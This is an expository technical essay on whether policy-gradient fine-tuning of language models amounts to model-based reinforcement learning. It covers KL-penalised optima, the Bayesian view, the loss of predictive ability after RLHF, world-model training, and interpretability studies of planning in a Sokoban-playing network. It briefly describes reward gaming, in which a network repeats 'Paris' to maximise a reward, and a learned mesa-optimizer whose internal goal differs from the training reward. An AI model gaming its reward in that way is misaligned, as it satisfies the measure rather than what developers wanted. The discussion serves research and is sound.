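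*PriorZero* (2026) uses a pretrained language model as a policy that supplies prior probabilities over actions, and trains a separate environment model from scratch as the system interacts with its surroundings. The environment model's value estimates provide the advantages for fine-tuning the language model. One reason for separating the two is to keep the learning of the dynamics "uncontaminated by token-level bias".

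In ordinary RLHF, the reward model scores responses and the frozen reference network limits drift, according to Manning's *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter on the method. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) says that the reward model "serves as the environment" at this stage, while the language model is the agent. In both descriptions, the reward model's predictions determine which responses score well.

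The pretrained network provides the starting parameters, so it determines which responses appear in the early rollouts and can be reinforced. Many training runs also keep a frozen copy throughout to compute the KL penalty. If any part of the procedure uses the pretrained network as an environment model, it should be the KL penalty.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which shows what the frozen copy contributes. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the best policy is

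$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

To find it, take the reference network's probability for each response and multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward. Then divide by $Z(x)$, the sum of all these products, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. One can rewrite the objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

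The term $\beta \log Z$ doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

In a well-known trick question, a bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Suppose the reference network gives the tempting wrong answer, "10 cents", 90% of the time. It gives the right answer as "5 cents" 9% of the time and as "0.05 dollars" 1% of the time. The checker accepts both forms, and $\beta$ is 0.5, so the factor for a right answer is $e^{1/0.5} = 7.39$.

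| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Factor | Product | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10 cents" | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.55 |
| "5 cents" | 0.09 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.41 |
| "0.05 dollars" | 0.01 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.074 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 1.639, and dividing by this gives the last column (which adds up to 1.01 because of rounding).

With these settings, the best policy still gives the wrong answer more than half the time. Its average reward is 0.45 and its penalty is 0.20, so it scores 0.25. Always answering "5 cents" would get a reward of 1 but a penalty of 1.20, for a score of −0.20, which is worse than the unchanged network's 0.10.

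The probabilities of the two right answers are in the ratio 9 to 1 before and after training. This holds for any $\beta$, because equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor. With $\beta = 0.1$, the wrong answer's probability falls to 0.04%, and the right answers get about 90% and 10%. The reward determines the right answers' total probability, which they split in the ratio set by the reference network.

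The frozen copy contributes a preference for "5 cents" over "0.05 dollars", which reflects how people usually write small sums of money. This preference doesn't depend on what would happen after either answer, and the formula has no term for predicting that. Any information about consequences has to come from $r$, which the checker supplies.

The formula also accounts for an experiment by Xu and colleagues, who fine-tuned a tiny model on one prompt with two possible responses, the tokens −1 and 1. After pretraining, the model gave −1 with probability 0.77 and 1 with probability 0.23. The aim was to make these probabilities match the preferences of the model's intended users, two thirds of whom preferred −1 and one third 1. REINFORCE with a KL penalty never produced this match. With a weak penalty the model gave −1 almost every time, and with a stronger one the probability of −1 stayed near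 0.77. Since the more popular response gets the higher reward and therefore the larger factor, the best policy can't raise the probability of the less popular one above its original 0.23, which is short of the 0.33 target.

Their own method, Inclusive Learning From Human Feedback, did reach the target. It samples two responses $A$ and $B$, asks a person which is better, and adjusts the network so that

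$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(A) + \pi(B)}$$

matches how often people prefer $A$. This is where the idea of the policy as its own reward function becomes useful, because the method needs neither a separate reward model nor a policy gradient. For the same reason, the result is about an alternative to PPO and GRPO and can't tell us whether those methods are model-based. Xu and colleagues also left tests on systems of practical scale for later.

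### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' theorem, which multiplies a prior by the likelihood of some evidence and renormalises. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the pretrained network as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. On this view, fine-tuning with a KL penalty is variational inference, which searches the distributions that a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior.

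In the bat-and-ball example, as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probabilities of the two right answers approach 90% and 10%. These are the pretrained network's own probabilities, given that the answer is right. Sampling from the pretrained network and discarding wrong answers would give the same distribution without any fine-tuning, though it takes about ten samples for each one kept. Korbak and colleagues regard it as a major advantage of their view that it separates the choice of a target distribution from the choice of a method for reaching it, such as fine-tuning or filtering.

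Korbak and colleagues also use it to explain the need for the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or divides it in any way among texts that tie. A blog version of the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, includes an example in which a network received a reward of 1 for any text containing "Paris". One mention earned the full reward, but the network learned to repeat the word as often as possible. Korbak and colleagues add that other methods work well by minimising a divergence without being reinforcement learning, and conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for thinking about fine-tuning.

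Even if fine-tuning is a Bayesian update of a generative model, that doesn't make the training model-based in the reinforcement learning sense. The generative model, which serves as the prior, is a distribution over complete responses. Korbak and colleagues say that language models have no notion of state in their setting, and without states there are no transitions to predict. The update changes how likely the network is to write each response. Learning about an environment would mean updating on observed transitions, such as what a program printed when it ran.

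The equivalence holds for any reference policy, even an untrained one. Suppose a network with random parameters gave each of the three answers a probability of one third. The same formula would give 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47, and the result would be just as Bayesian. If the equivalence made fine-tuning model-based, it would also make every policy-gradient method with a KL penalty model-based, including one that starts from random parameters. The equivalence is therefore not evidence that the pretrained network contains an environment model, though it may well contain one.

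One kind of Bayesian conditioning would use the network's predictions. Suppose a network has been trained on many coding sessions, each with a command followed by a test result. It gives command $A$ a probability of 0.8 and command $B$ a probability of 0.2, but predicts that the tests will pass 10% of the time after $A$ and 60% of the time after $B$. Conditioning on a pass gives weights of $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$ and $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, so $B$ becomes the more likely choice, at 60%. The network's forecasts changed the decision, so if they were wrong, the decision would be wrong too. PPO and GRPO instead run the command and use the actual test result in place of a forecast.

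### When the environment answers back

The Bayesian reading is harder to apply once the system uses tools. A commenter on the blog version asks whether it still holds when the network queries a search engine or talks to a person, since the best policy then depends on the responses. According to the reply, this is indeed a difference between policies and generative models, and the remaining disagreement may be about whether one wants a language model to be a decision-maker acting in a world or a model of a distribution over texts.

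*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for an agent's whole trajectory, and the best distribution is again the original one multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and renormalised. Training can reach that distribution only if it can change every part of the trajectory that needs changing. It usually can't when the trajectory includes a website's responses, because training can't change how the website responds.

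Suppose an assistant can consult an archive, which always gives a partial answer worth 0.5, or a live website. The website works half the time and then gives an answer worth 1; otherwise the reward is 0. The pretrained network chooses each source half the time, and $\beta$ is again 0.5. Both sources are worth 0.5 on average, so the best policy stays at 50% each. Reweighting whole trajectories gives a different answer:

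| Trajectory | Original probability | Factor | Reweighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.50 | 2.72 | 0.39 |
| Website, working | 0.25 | 7.39 | 0.53 |
| Website, down | 0.25 | 1 | 0.07 |

The website now gets 61%, and it appears to work 88% of the time that the assistant uses it. But training the assistant doesn't change how often the website works. Finding the best policy requires keeping the website's behaviour fixed and averaging over it, which takes either a model of the website or repeated attempts to use it. Korbak and colleagues mention that control as inference, the general framework behind their argument, represents the environment's dynamics explicitly. Their version can omit the dynamics only because it covers a single response, where there are none worth modelling.

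The pretrained network could have served as the missing environment model here, since it may encode some information about how often such websites fail. A developer could have it imitate the website during training, and Zhu lists several systems that use language models as separate simulators for web agents. In standard training with real tools, the model instead calls the tools and learns from the results.

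Even for single responses, the formula describes the result of completed training, which developers rarely reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading but notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance. It reports a finding that, at the same distance, the penalty produces higher reward from the imperfect reward model but no more of what people wanted. Another commenter on the blog version says that a well-tuned PPO can do without the penalty, because PPO already limits each step. Korbak and colleagues say they can't explain why, during RLHF, the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting point.

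Where developers do keep the penalty, it applies only to tokens that the network itself chose, as the policy gradient does. It therefore doesn't directly protect any environment models that pretraining produced, even though these share parameters with the policy that training is changing.

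## What predictive knowledge remains after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning could leave a pretrained network's predictions about its surroundings unchanged, damage them, or improve them as a by-product of learning to act. Researchers have found some evidence for each outcome, partly because they have measured different things.

### Worse predictions of text

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared two pretrained networks, Llama 2 and OLMo, with chat versions that had gone through RLHF. They measured how well each network predicted existing documents, using perplexity:

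$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. A perplexity of 6 means the network was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. The chat versions had higher perplexity on nine collections of text, including encyclopaedia articles, news stories and scientific papers. More surprisingly, they also had higher perplexity on conversations with assistants, the kind of text their training targeted.

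Li and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was still there and fine-tuning had changed only the final output. They trained both the base and chat versions further on text from the same collections, and the chat versions still predicted text less well. The researchers conclude only that the lost ability is not trivial to recover.

Perplexity heavily penalises overconfidence, so another test used only the ranking of words, not their probabilities. The network had to predict the last word of a story passage, and its score was the number of wrong words it ranked above the right one. After RLHF, this number rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The share of words predicted exactly right fell from 68.4% to 56.7% for the smaller network, but only from 67.6% to 66.5% for the larger one.

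The chat versions were very good at predicting their own text. When continuing its own writing, a chat version gave its most likely token a probability of nearly 0.9 on average, compared with less than 0.7 for the pretrained networks. The chat versions also repeated phrases across responses, with the most common ten-token phrase appearing in about 60 of 100 responses to the same prompt. Li and colleagues hypothesize that the decline in predicting other people's text happened because a network needs to keep its own future text predictable in order to write a long, coherent response. They suggest that any training method will therefore cause the network to lose some of this ability, but their experiments don't establish that the loss is unavoidable.

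A network can also get worse at predicting text without getting much worse at predicting the consequences of actions. Suppose that when someone tries to open a file that is probably missing, the computer prints "No such file or directory" 60% of the time and "File not found" 30% of the time, and the file opens in the other 10%. The pretrained network predicts exactly these probabilities, while the fine-tuned network gives 97%, 1% and 2%. If we count each outcome as one token, the perplexity rises from 2.5 to 6.0, mostly because the fine-tuned network is worse at predicting which error message will appear. Both networks still give a high probability that the attempt will fail, 90% and 98%, and most decisions depend only on whether it fails.

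Li and colleagues' comparison also includes the effects of all training between the pretrained network and the finished chat version, including supervised fine-tuning. For one of the chat versions, Tulu 2, the preference training was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses stored comparisons and no policy gradient. So these results don't show how much of the decline, if any, came from reinforcement learning.

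### New abilities or reweighted ones

For outcome-based reinforcement learning, the main dispute is about which problems a network can solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. The networks trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems with a single attempt, but the pretrained networks caught up and then solved more as the number of attempts grew.

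A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen. Before training, the network solves the first problem 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each, its average score rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the pretrained network is almost certain to solve both (the chance for the second is $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or 99.4%), while the trained one solves only the first. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training mostly made the network better at finding solutions it could already produce. Their conclusion fits the KL-penalised optimum, which only reweights the reference network's responses.

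Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that a network given hundreds of attempts at a maths problem will sometimes reach the right number through bad reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained networks kept their advantage at large $k$. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, trained a small network for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the starting network had failed on every attempt. But the starting network had already learned from the output of a stronger reasoning model, so this was not a comparison with a network that had only been pretrained.

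Part of the disagreement is about what should count as new. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking no answer is new. But if a correct proof has a probability of one in a trillion, nobody will find it by sampling, and training that raises the probability to one half has in practice added an ability.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* examines why RLHF can outperform training directly on human comparisons, even though turning the comparisons into a reward model can only lose information and sampling from the policy can't create any. The paper proves that the two methods reach the same policies under idealised assumptions, but in practice they don't. In a summarisation task, a network with 1.4 billion parameters was trained directly on human comparisons, and GPT-4o preferred its summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time. The figure rose to 56.1%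 when the network instead learned from its own summaries, ranked by a reward model trained on the same comparisons. Both versions used DPO, so this is evidence about sampling and reward models, not about PPO or GRPO specifically. The paper's preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so training has to search only among policies that are best according to some simple judge. If this is right, a network can get noticeably better at a task without learning anything new about the world.

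A test suite or a website supplies new information, but little of it reaches the policy gradient. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per rollout, regardless of the rollout's length. The text that a tool returns may contain thousands of bits about how the tool behaves, but GRPO doesn't train the network to predict that text. Ordinary outcome-based training would therefore be a slow way to learn an environment model, which suggests that most of a fine-tuned network's predictive knowledge about the consequences of actions comes from earlier training. The dispute over pass@k can't confirm this because pass@k measures whether problems are solved, not whether predictions are correct.

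### Training on next states

Two recent methods do train the network on what its environment returns. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from recordings of an expert at work. At each point in a recording, the network proposes several alternatives to the expert's action, and the researchers execute them and save the results. On a flight-booking site, for example, the network might enter an invalid date and get an error message. The network then learns to predict the next state from the current state and the action, which is the usual objective for training environment models, and afterwards learns to imitate the expert. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with imitation alone on three small networks in eight environments, using the same number of training steps. It did better in all 24 cases, by between 0.9 and 18.4 percentage points. The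 largest gain was in a simulated online shop, where the smallest network succeeded 60.2% of the time, compared with 41.8% after imitation alone.

The alternative actions might have helped only as examples of what not to do. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train a network to prefer the expert's action to the alternatives, without showing it what any action led to. In the online shop, this network succeeded 53.1% of the time, compared with 47.3% for imitation alone and 58.6% for next-state prediction. After further outcome-based training with GRPO in three environments, the networks that had learned to predict next states finished ahead of those that had only imitated, so GRPO did not make up the difference within the steps used.

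*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) uses GRPO itself to train the predictions. Given the history and a proposed action, the network generates reasoning about what will happen, then a prediction of the next state. A separate network compares the meaning of the prediction with what the environment returned, and the reward is 1 if the two are close enough and 0 otherwise. For responses from software tools, the reward instead depends on how much the wording overlaps. After this stage, the network can undergo ordinary outcome-based training.

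The method is neither strictly model-free nor model-based, because it teaches the network an environment model but doesn't use that model's predictions to choose actions or to generate experience for later training. It also shows that a policy-gradient method can train an environment model if the reward depends on the accuracy of the network's predictions.

The paper reports that the networks predicted more accurately after this training. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the share of predictions that earned the reward rose from 16.8% to 76.2%. In τ² Bench, which simulates customer service with tools, it rose from 18.9% to 73.8%. Human annotators, who didn't know which network had made each prediction, used a stricter standard and accepted a prediction only if it contained everything important for the task. By their count, accuracy rose from 11% to 67% in ALFWorld and from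 13% to 61% in τ² Bench.

The low starting figures seem to be only weak evidence against the idea that pretraining provides a ready-made environment model, because the test requires more than understanding actions. When the action is "go to countertop 1", the network has to guess what is on a countertop it hasn't seen. In one example, the trained network predicted a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork, but the countertop held butter knives, forks, sponges and wine bottles, among other things. A network could know that walking to a countertop reveals what is on it and still fail, because it doesn't know which objects are usually in this simulator's kitchens. Both networks had also already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the figures don't measure how accurate the pretrained networks were.

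The success rates on the tasks give a second kind of evidence:

| Training | ALFWorld | τ² Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Next-state prediction with GRPO | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Outcome-based GRPO | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Next-state prediction with GRPO, then outcome-based GRPO | 87.9% | 43.7% |

Learning to predict made the networks better at acting, even though no reward depended on success at the tasks. On τ² Bench, it helped about as much as training on success did. The researchers also trained networks with a reward for correct formatting alone, and these improved only to 15.1% and 32.2%, so practice with the format doesn't explain much of the gain. Outcome-based training worked better after next-state training than without it, which suggests that outcome-based training alone doesn't teach the network everything useful about its environment. The paper measures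 prediction accuracy before and after next-state training but not after outcome-based training alone, so it doesn't show directly whether learning to act improves or damages the predictions.

These networks are much smaller than the strongest current systems, which may predict far better without special training. Zhang and colleagues found that their gains persisted in a network with 70 billion parameters. The weakest network in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* had difficulty turning its new predictive knowledge into better actions in τ² Bench.

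The same paper has some evidence that policy-gradient training preserves existing knowledge better than supervised fine-tuning does. The researchers trained one copy of a network to predict next states with GRPO and another with supervised fine-tuning, using identical data from ALFWorld. On a test of general knowledge, the score fell from 77.3 to 74.9 with GRPO and to 67.2 with supervised fine-tuning, which also changed more of the parameters. This makes it more plausible that supervised fine-tuning caused some of the decline that Li and colleagues found, although general-knowledge questions don't test whether a network can predict consequences either.

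A network can also get its environment model from the prompt. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent the source code of various games and control tasks, which they call a "readable world model". The agent used the code to write programs that matched or outperformed policies from conventional reinforcement learning, with much less trial and error. The researchers supplied this model, so the result isn't evidence that the network already contained one. Access to the source code helped, which suggests that the network's existing knowledge of these environments was incomplete.

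### Why a capable agent must contain an environment model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy alone is enough to calculate an approximate model of its environment. The proof applies to any training method, including model-free ones. The paper is a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal models because the world is its own best model.

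The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same situation. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. A subgoal might be to reach a particular state eventually, or to be in it at the next step. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent has to succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would, so an agent with $\delta = 0$ is optimal.

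The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose an unreliable software test passes 70% of the time, and we want to extract this number from a coding assistant without asking for it. We give the assistant a goal with two options. If it starts by typing A, the test must pass at most $k$ times in the next ten runs. If it starts by typing B, the test must pass more than $k$ times. A competent assistant picks the likelier option:

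| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ passes | Chance of more than $k$ passes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | B |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | B |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | A |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | A |

The assistant switches from B to A at $k = 7$, so we estimate the probability as 7/10. We can do the same for every other action and result until we have the whole environment model. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, since an assistant facing a test that passes 72% of the time would switch at the same point. More runs give a finer estimate, which is why the theorem needs deep goals. The error in the estimate $\hat P$ of a transition probability $P$ is at most

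$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.7$ and $n = 101$, the error bound is 0.065 for a perfect agent. For an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible one, it is 0.2, which is not very informative. But if that agent maintains the same relative success rate on goals of depth 10,001, the bound falls to 0.02. So even an agent that usually fails needs an accurate model to sustain that rate on such deep goals.

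The guarantee is weak for rare events. Suppose an action destroys a user's data one time in a thousand, so $P = 0.001$. Even for a perfect agent with $n = 101$, the error can be 0.0045, more than four times the true probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions at that depth and still badly misjudge how often such accidents happen.

Richens and colleagues also prove that their result doesn't hold for agents that only need to achieve goals in one step. Nobody can extract a useful bound on the transition probabilities from such an agent, even if it is optimal. RLHF on single responses fits this case if we treat the whole response as one action. The training then doesn't require the network to achieve anything beyond the immediate result, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an environment model.

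### Whether language models meet the assumptions

Language models don't fit the theorem's original assumptions well, because they usually sample their outputs at random and see only part of the environment, such as the text that a website returns but not the database behind it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents with these limitations. For agents that choose at random, the extension requires $\delta$ to be below one half. This limit is needed because an agent could toss a coin between A and B in every bet, then do its best, and win half the time whatever the probabilities are. Such an agent is always at least half as successful as the best agent, but nothing about the test can be inferred from its choices.

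The requirement that every state be reachable from every other is a bigger problem. A coding assistant that deletes a file without a backup can't return to the state where the file existed. In the token-by-token description, the text only gets longer, so no state recurs. Real websites and software also change, while the theorem assumes fixed probabilities.

The competence condition also requires the agent to do well on every goal in a certain family, whereas benchmarks report an average over tasks. A network that succeeds at 90% of tasks could fail completely at the rest, and the bets are odd enough that ordinary training might never have prepared it for them. This requirement may matter less in practice, since the proof needs only a small subset of the goals, and in experiments Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models from agents that strongly violated the competence condition.

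So the theorem doesn't prove that any existing language model contains an environment model, but it does make it hard to argue that a network lacks one just because its training was model-free. If reinforcement learning makes a network reliably better at long tasks in an environment that roughly fits the theorem's assumptions, the environment model recoverable from its policy should tend to become more accurate, even though GRPO doesn't reward accurate predictions. This could happen while the network gets worse at predicting text in general, a decline that Li and colleagues found.

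But an agent need not use the model that can be recovered from it. In the example with the unreliable test, we worked out the 70% estimate by comparing the assistant's answers to several bets. The assistant might never have represented that number. A gigantic table listing the right action for every goal and every history would also satisfy the theorem, and we could extract an environment model from it, even though choosing an action from the table takes only a lookup and no prediction.

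## Planning found inside networks trained by model-free methods

A planner and a big enough lookup table can behave identically, so telling them apart requires looking inside the network. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for a small network that plays a puzzle game. It started from random parameters and learned by a model-free method, so any planning it does can't have come from pretraining.

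### What would show that a network plans

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to handle unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data, and perform better when given more time to compute. They preferred this to a definition that requires explicit look-ahead, which would exclude even a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly.

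A large collection of good rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, though. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look inside the network as well. Four kinds of evidence bear on whether it plans:

1. It represents actions or states that are still in the future.
2. These representations cause its choices, so changing them changes what it does.
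3. It evaluates alternatives and drops those that lead somewhere bad.
4. It gets better results with more computation.

Representing future actions does not by itself show that a network compares alternatives. Someone who drives to work the same way every day can tell you the next three turns without having compared any routes. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, and search, which generates several plans and selects the one with the highest value. A benefit from extra computation is also only suggestive, since the network might be using the time to take in its surroundings.

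### Sokoban and the network that plays it

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a grid with walls. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single bad push can make the level unsolvable. A player who always pushes the nearest box to the nearest target will often block the way for another box.

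Guez and colleagues introduced the network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). The version that later researchers studied most makes three passes through a stack of three layers before every move and carries its memory from one move to the next. The memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. The design has no component for predicting the next position or searching through moves.

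Guez and colleagues trained the DRC with an actor-critic method, which, like PPO, combines a policy gradient with a critic. After a billion steps, it solved 99% of unseen test levels, while a rival design with a built-in component for simulating the future solved 84%. When the researchers made the trained DRC wait for up to ten steps before its first move, its results on harder levels improved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network without the board-shaped memory didn't benefit from waiting.

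### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained a network of this type and looked for plans in its memory. For each square, they asked from which direction the player would next step onto it, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never.

The researchers tried to read the answers from the network's memory with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that multiply a network's internal numbers by fixed weights and add them up. Each layer stores 32 numbers per square, and there are five possible answers, so the smallest probe had only 160 weights. Such a probe is far too simple to solve the puzzle by itself. Probes trained on the picture of the board instead did much worse, so the network had already computed much of what it was going to do.

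When the answers are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues also saw the routes develop from one pass to the next. Some grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target, and several grew at the same time. They compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from both ends of a problem until the two searches meet. In one example, the network first formed a direct route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which box would go to which target.

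The network's plans improved when it had more time to compute. When it was made to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes, the decoded plan matched its later moves more and more closely. Copies of the network saved during training reliably benefited from waiting only once the probes could read their plans well.

Bush and colleagues edited the plans to test whether they cause the moves. They built levels with a short route and a long route, in which the network would normally take the short one. Each probe has a set of weights for each answer, and adding these weights to the memory of a square pushes the network towards representing that answer there. The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for a single arrow to the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the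 long route. For comparison, they made edits of about the same size with random weights.

| Layer edited | Player's route changed | Same, random edit | Box's route changed | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each percentage is an average over five sets of edits to 200 levels. Results for the random edits varied very widely, so the difference for boxes in the first layer is weaker evidence than it looks, but the other differences are large. The edit specified only the start of the long route, so the network had to supply the rest. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changes to the long route. This is hard to explain if the arrows are only a by-product of a decision made elsewhere.

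### How the network builds its plans

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a DRC on difficult levels at about the same time. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they edited the planned direction of a box, the network moved the box in the new direction about half the time. The edits seemed to fail mainly when the new direction would get the box stuck. When they counted an edit as successful if at least one of the three alternative directions worked without getting the box stuck, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

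The network also sometimes walks in circles before making an irreversible push, and its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. It learned to do this even though training penalized every step, so the benefit of the extra planning time evidently outweighed the penalty.

But they found no sign that the network compared plans. They looked for a stored value for each plan and found none, and extra thinking time didn't help more on levels that took a standard search algorithm longer to solve. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network improves a single plan and doesn't search.

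Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the network's parameters and reached a different view. They found that individual channels of the memory (a channel holds one number for every square) represent movement in a particular direction. If the "right" channel is active at a square, the plan is to push a box right at that square. Erasing what these direction channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other channels lowered it by 10.5%. The smaller number of other channels doesn't fully explain this difference, since erasing the same number of direction channels lowered the share by 41.3%.

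In rough outline, the network builds a route by first activating a few squares next to each box and each target. It then spreads this activity using a small pattern of weights that it applies at every square. In the "right" channel, activity spreads to the next square on the right, which is where a box would be after a push to the right. Other weights spread activity from one direction's channel to another's, so routes can turn corners. Walls produce negative activity, which stops a route from growing and then travels back along it, cancelling the steps that led into the wall. A different route can then form.

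If two routes from the same box remain, the channels for their first moves suppress each other until only the stronger one is left. In a level built with two equally good routes, cutting the connections responsible for this suppression left both routes active. So the network has a mechanism for choosing between alternatives, which the earlier study did not find. The main parts of this mechanism also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starts.

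The weights that spread activity are part of an environment model, because they encode how each move changes a position. The network learned them even though training rewarded it only for moving boxes and finishing levels, not for making predictions. So a model-free algorithm produced a network that contains part of an environment model and plans with it.

The network's evaluation of alternatives is crude, however. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, so shorter routes earned more, but the route channels don't represent length. Shorter routes usually win because they connect a box to its target sooner, which is arguably not much of an evaluation. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. They consider the network a *mesa-optimizer*, meaning a system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning, with an internal value that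 differs from the training reward in a harmless way. The network also abandons routes because they run into walls, which amounts to rejecting an action because of where it leads.

Some of this probably depends on the network's design. A memory shaped like the board can easily store a route as a line of active squares, and repeated passes can easily extend the line. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network without recurrent memory and in an agent trained on a version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

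### The two-step task

Psychologists distinguish model-based from model-free choice by behaviour alone. The revaluation test usually gives one informative choice per subject, while the two-step task gives hundreds. On each trial of the two-step task, the subject chooses action A or action B. Action A usually leads to state *a* and action B to state *b*, but sometimes each leads to the other state. Each state gives a reward with some probability, which changes during the experiment.

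Trials with a rare transition distinguish the two kinds of learner. Suppose the subject chooses A, ends up in *b*, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A was followed by a reward. A model-based learner raises its estimate of *b*'s value and switches to B, because B usually leads there.

For example, suppose the usual transition happens 80% of the time, and one of the states pays off 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the subject had no idea which state was better, one reward in *b* makes it 90% likely that *b* is the good one. The chance of a reward is then $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ in *b* and 0.18 in *a*. For the two actions this gives

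$$A:\; 0.8 \times 0.18 + 0.2 \times 0.82 = 0.31 \qquad B:\; 0.8 \times 0.82 + 0.2 \times 0.18 = 0.69$$

So B is more than twice as good, even though A is the action that has just been rewarded.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a small recurrent network on this version of the task, with a small chance on every trial that the good and bad states would swap. They used a model-free actor-critic method for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, then froze the network's weights and tested it on 300 more episodes. With its weights fixed, the network could adapt only through its internal activity, which carried information about recent actions and rewards from one trial to the next.

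The frozen network behaved like a model-based learner, tending to switch choices after a reward that followed a rare transition. Its prediction errors, which measure how much better or worse each step turned out than the network had estimated, also resembled those of a model-based algorithm. The model-based errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors, while the component unique to a model-free algorithm's errors accounted for almost none.

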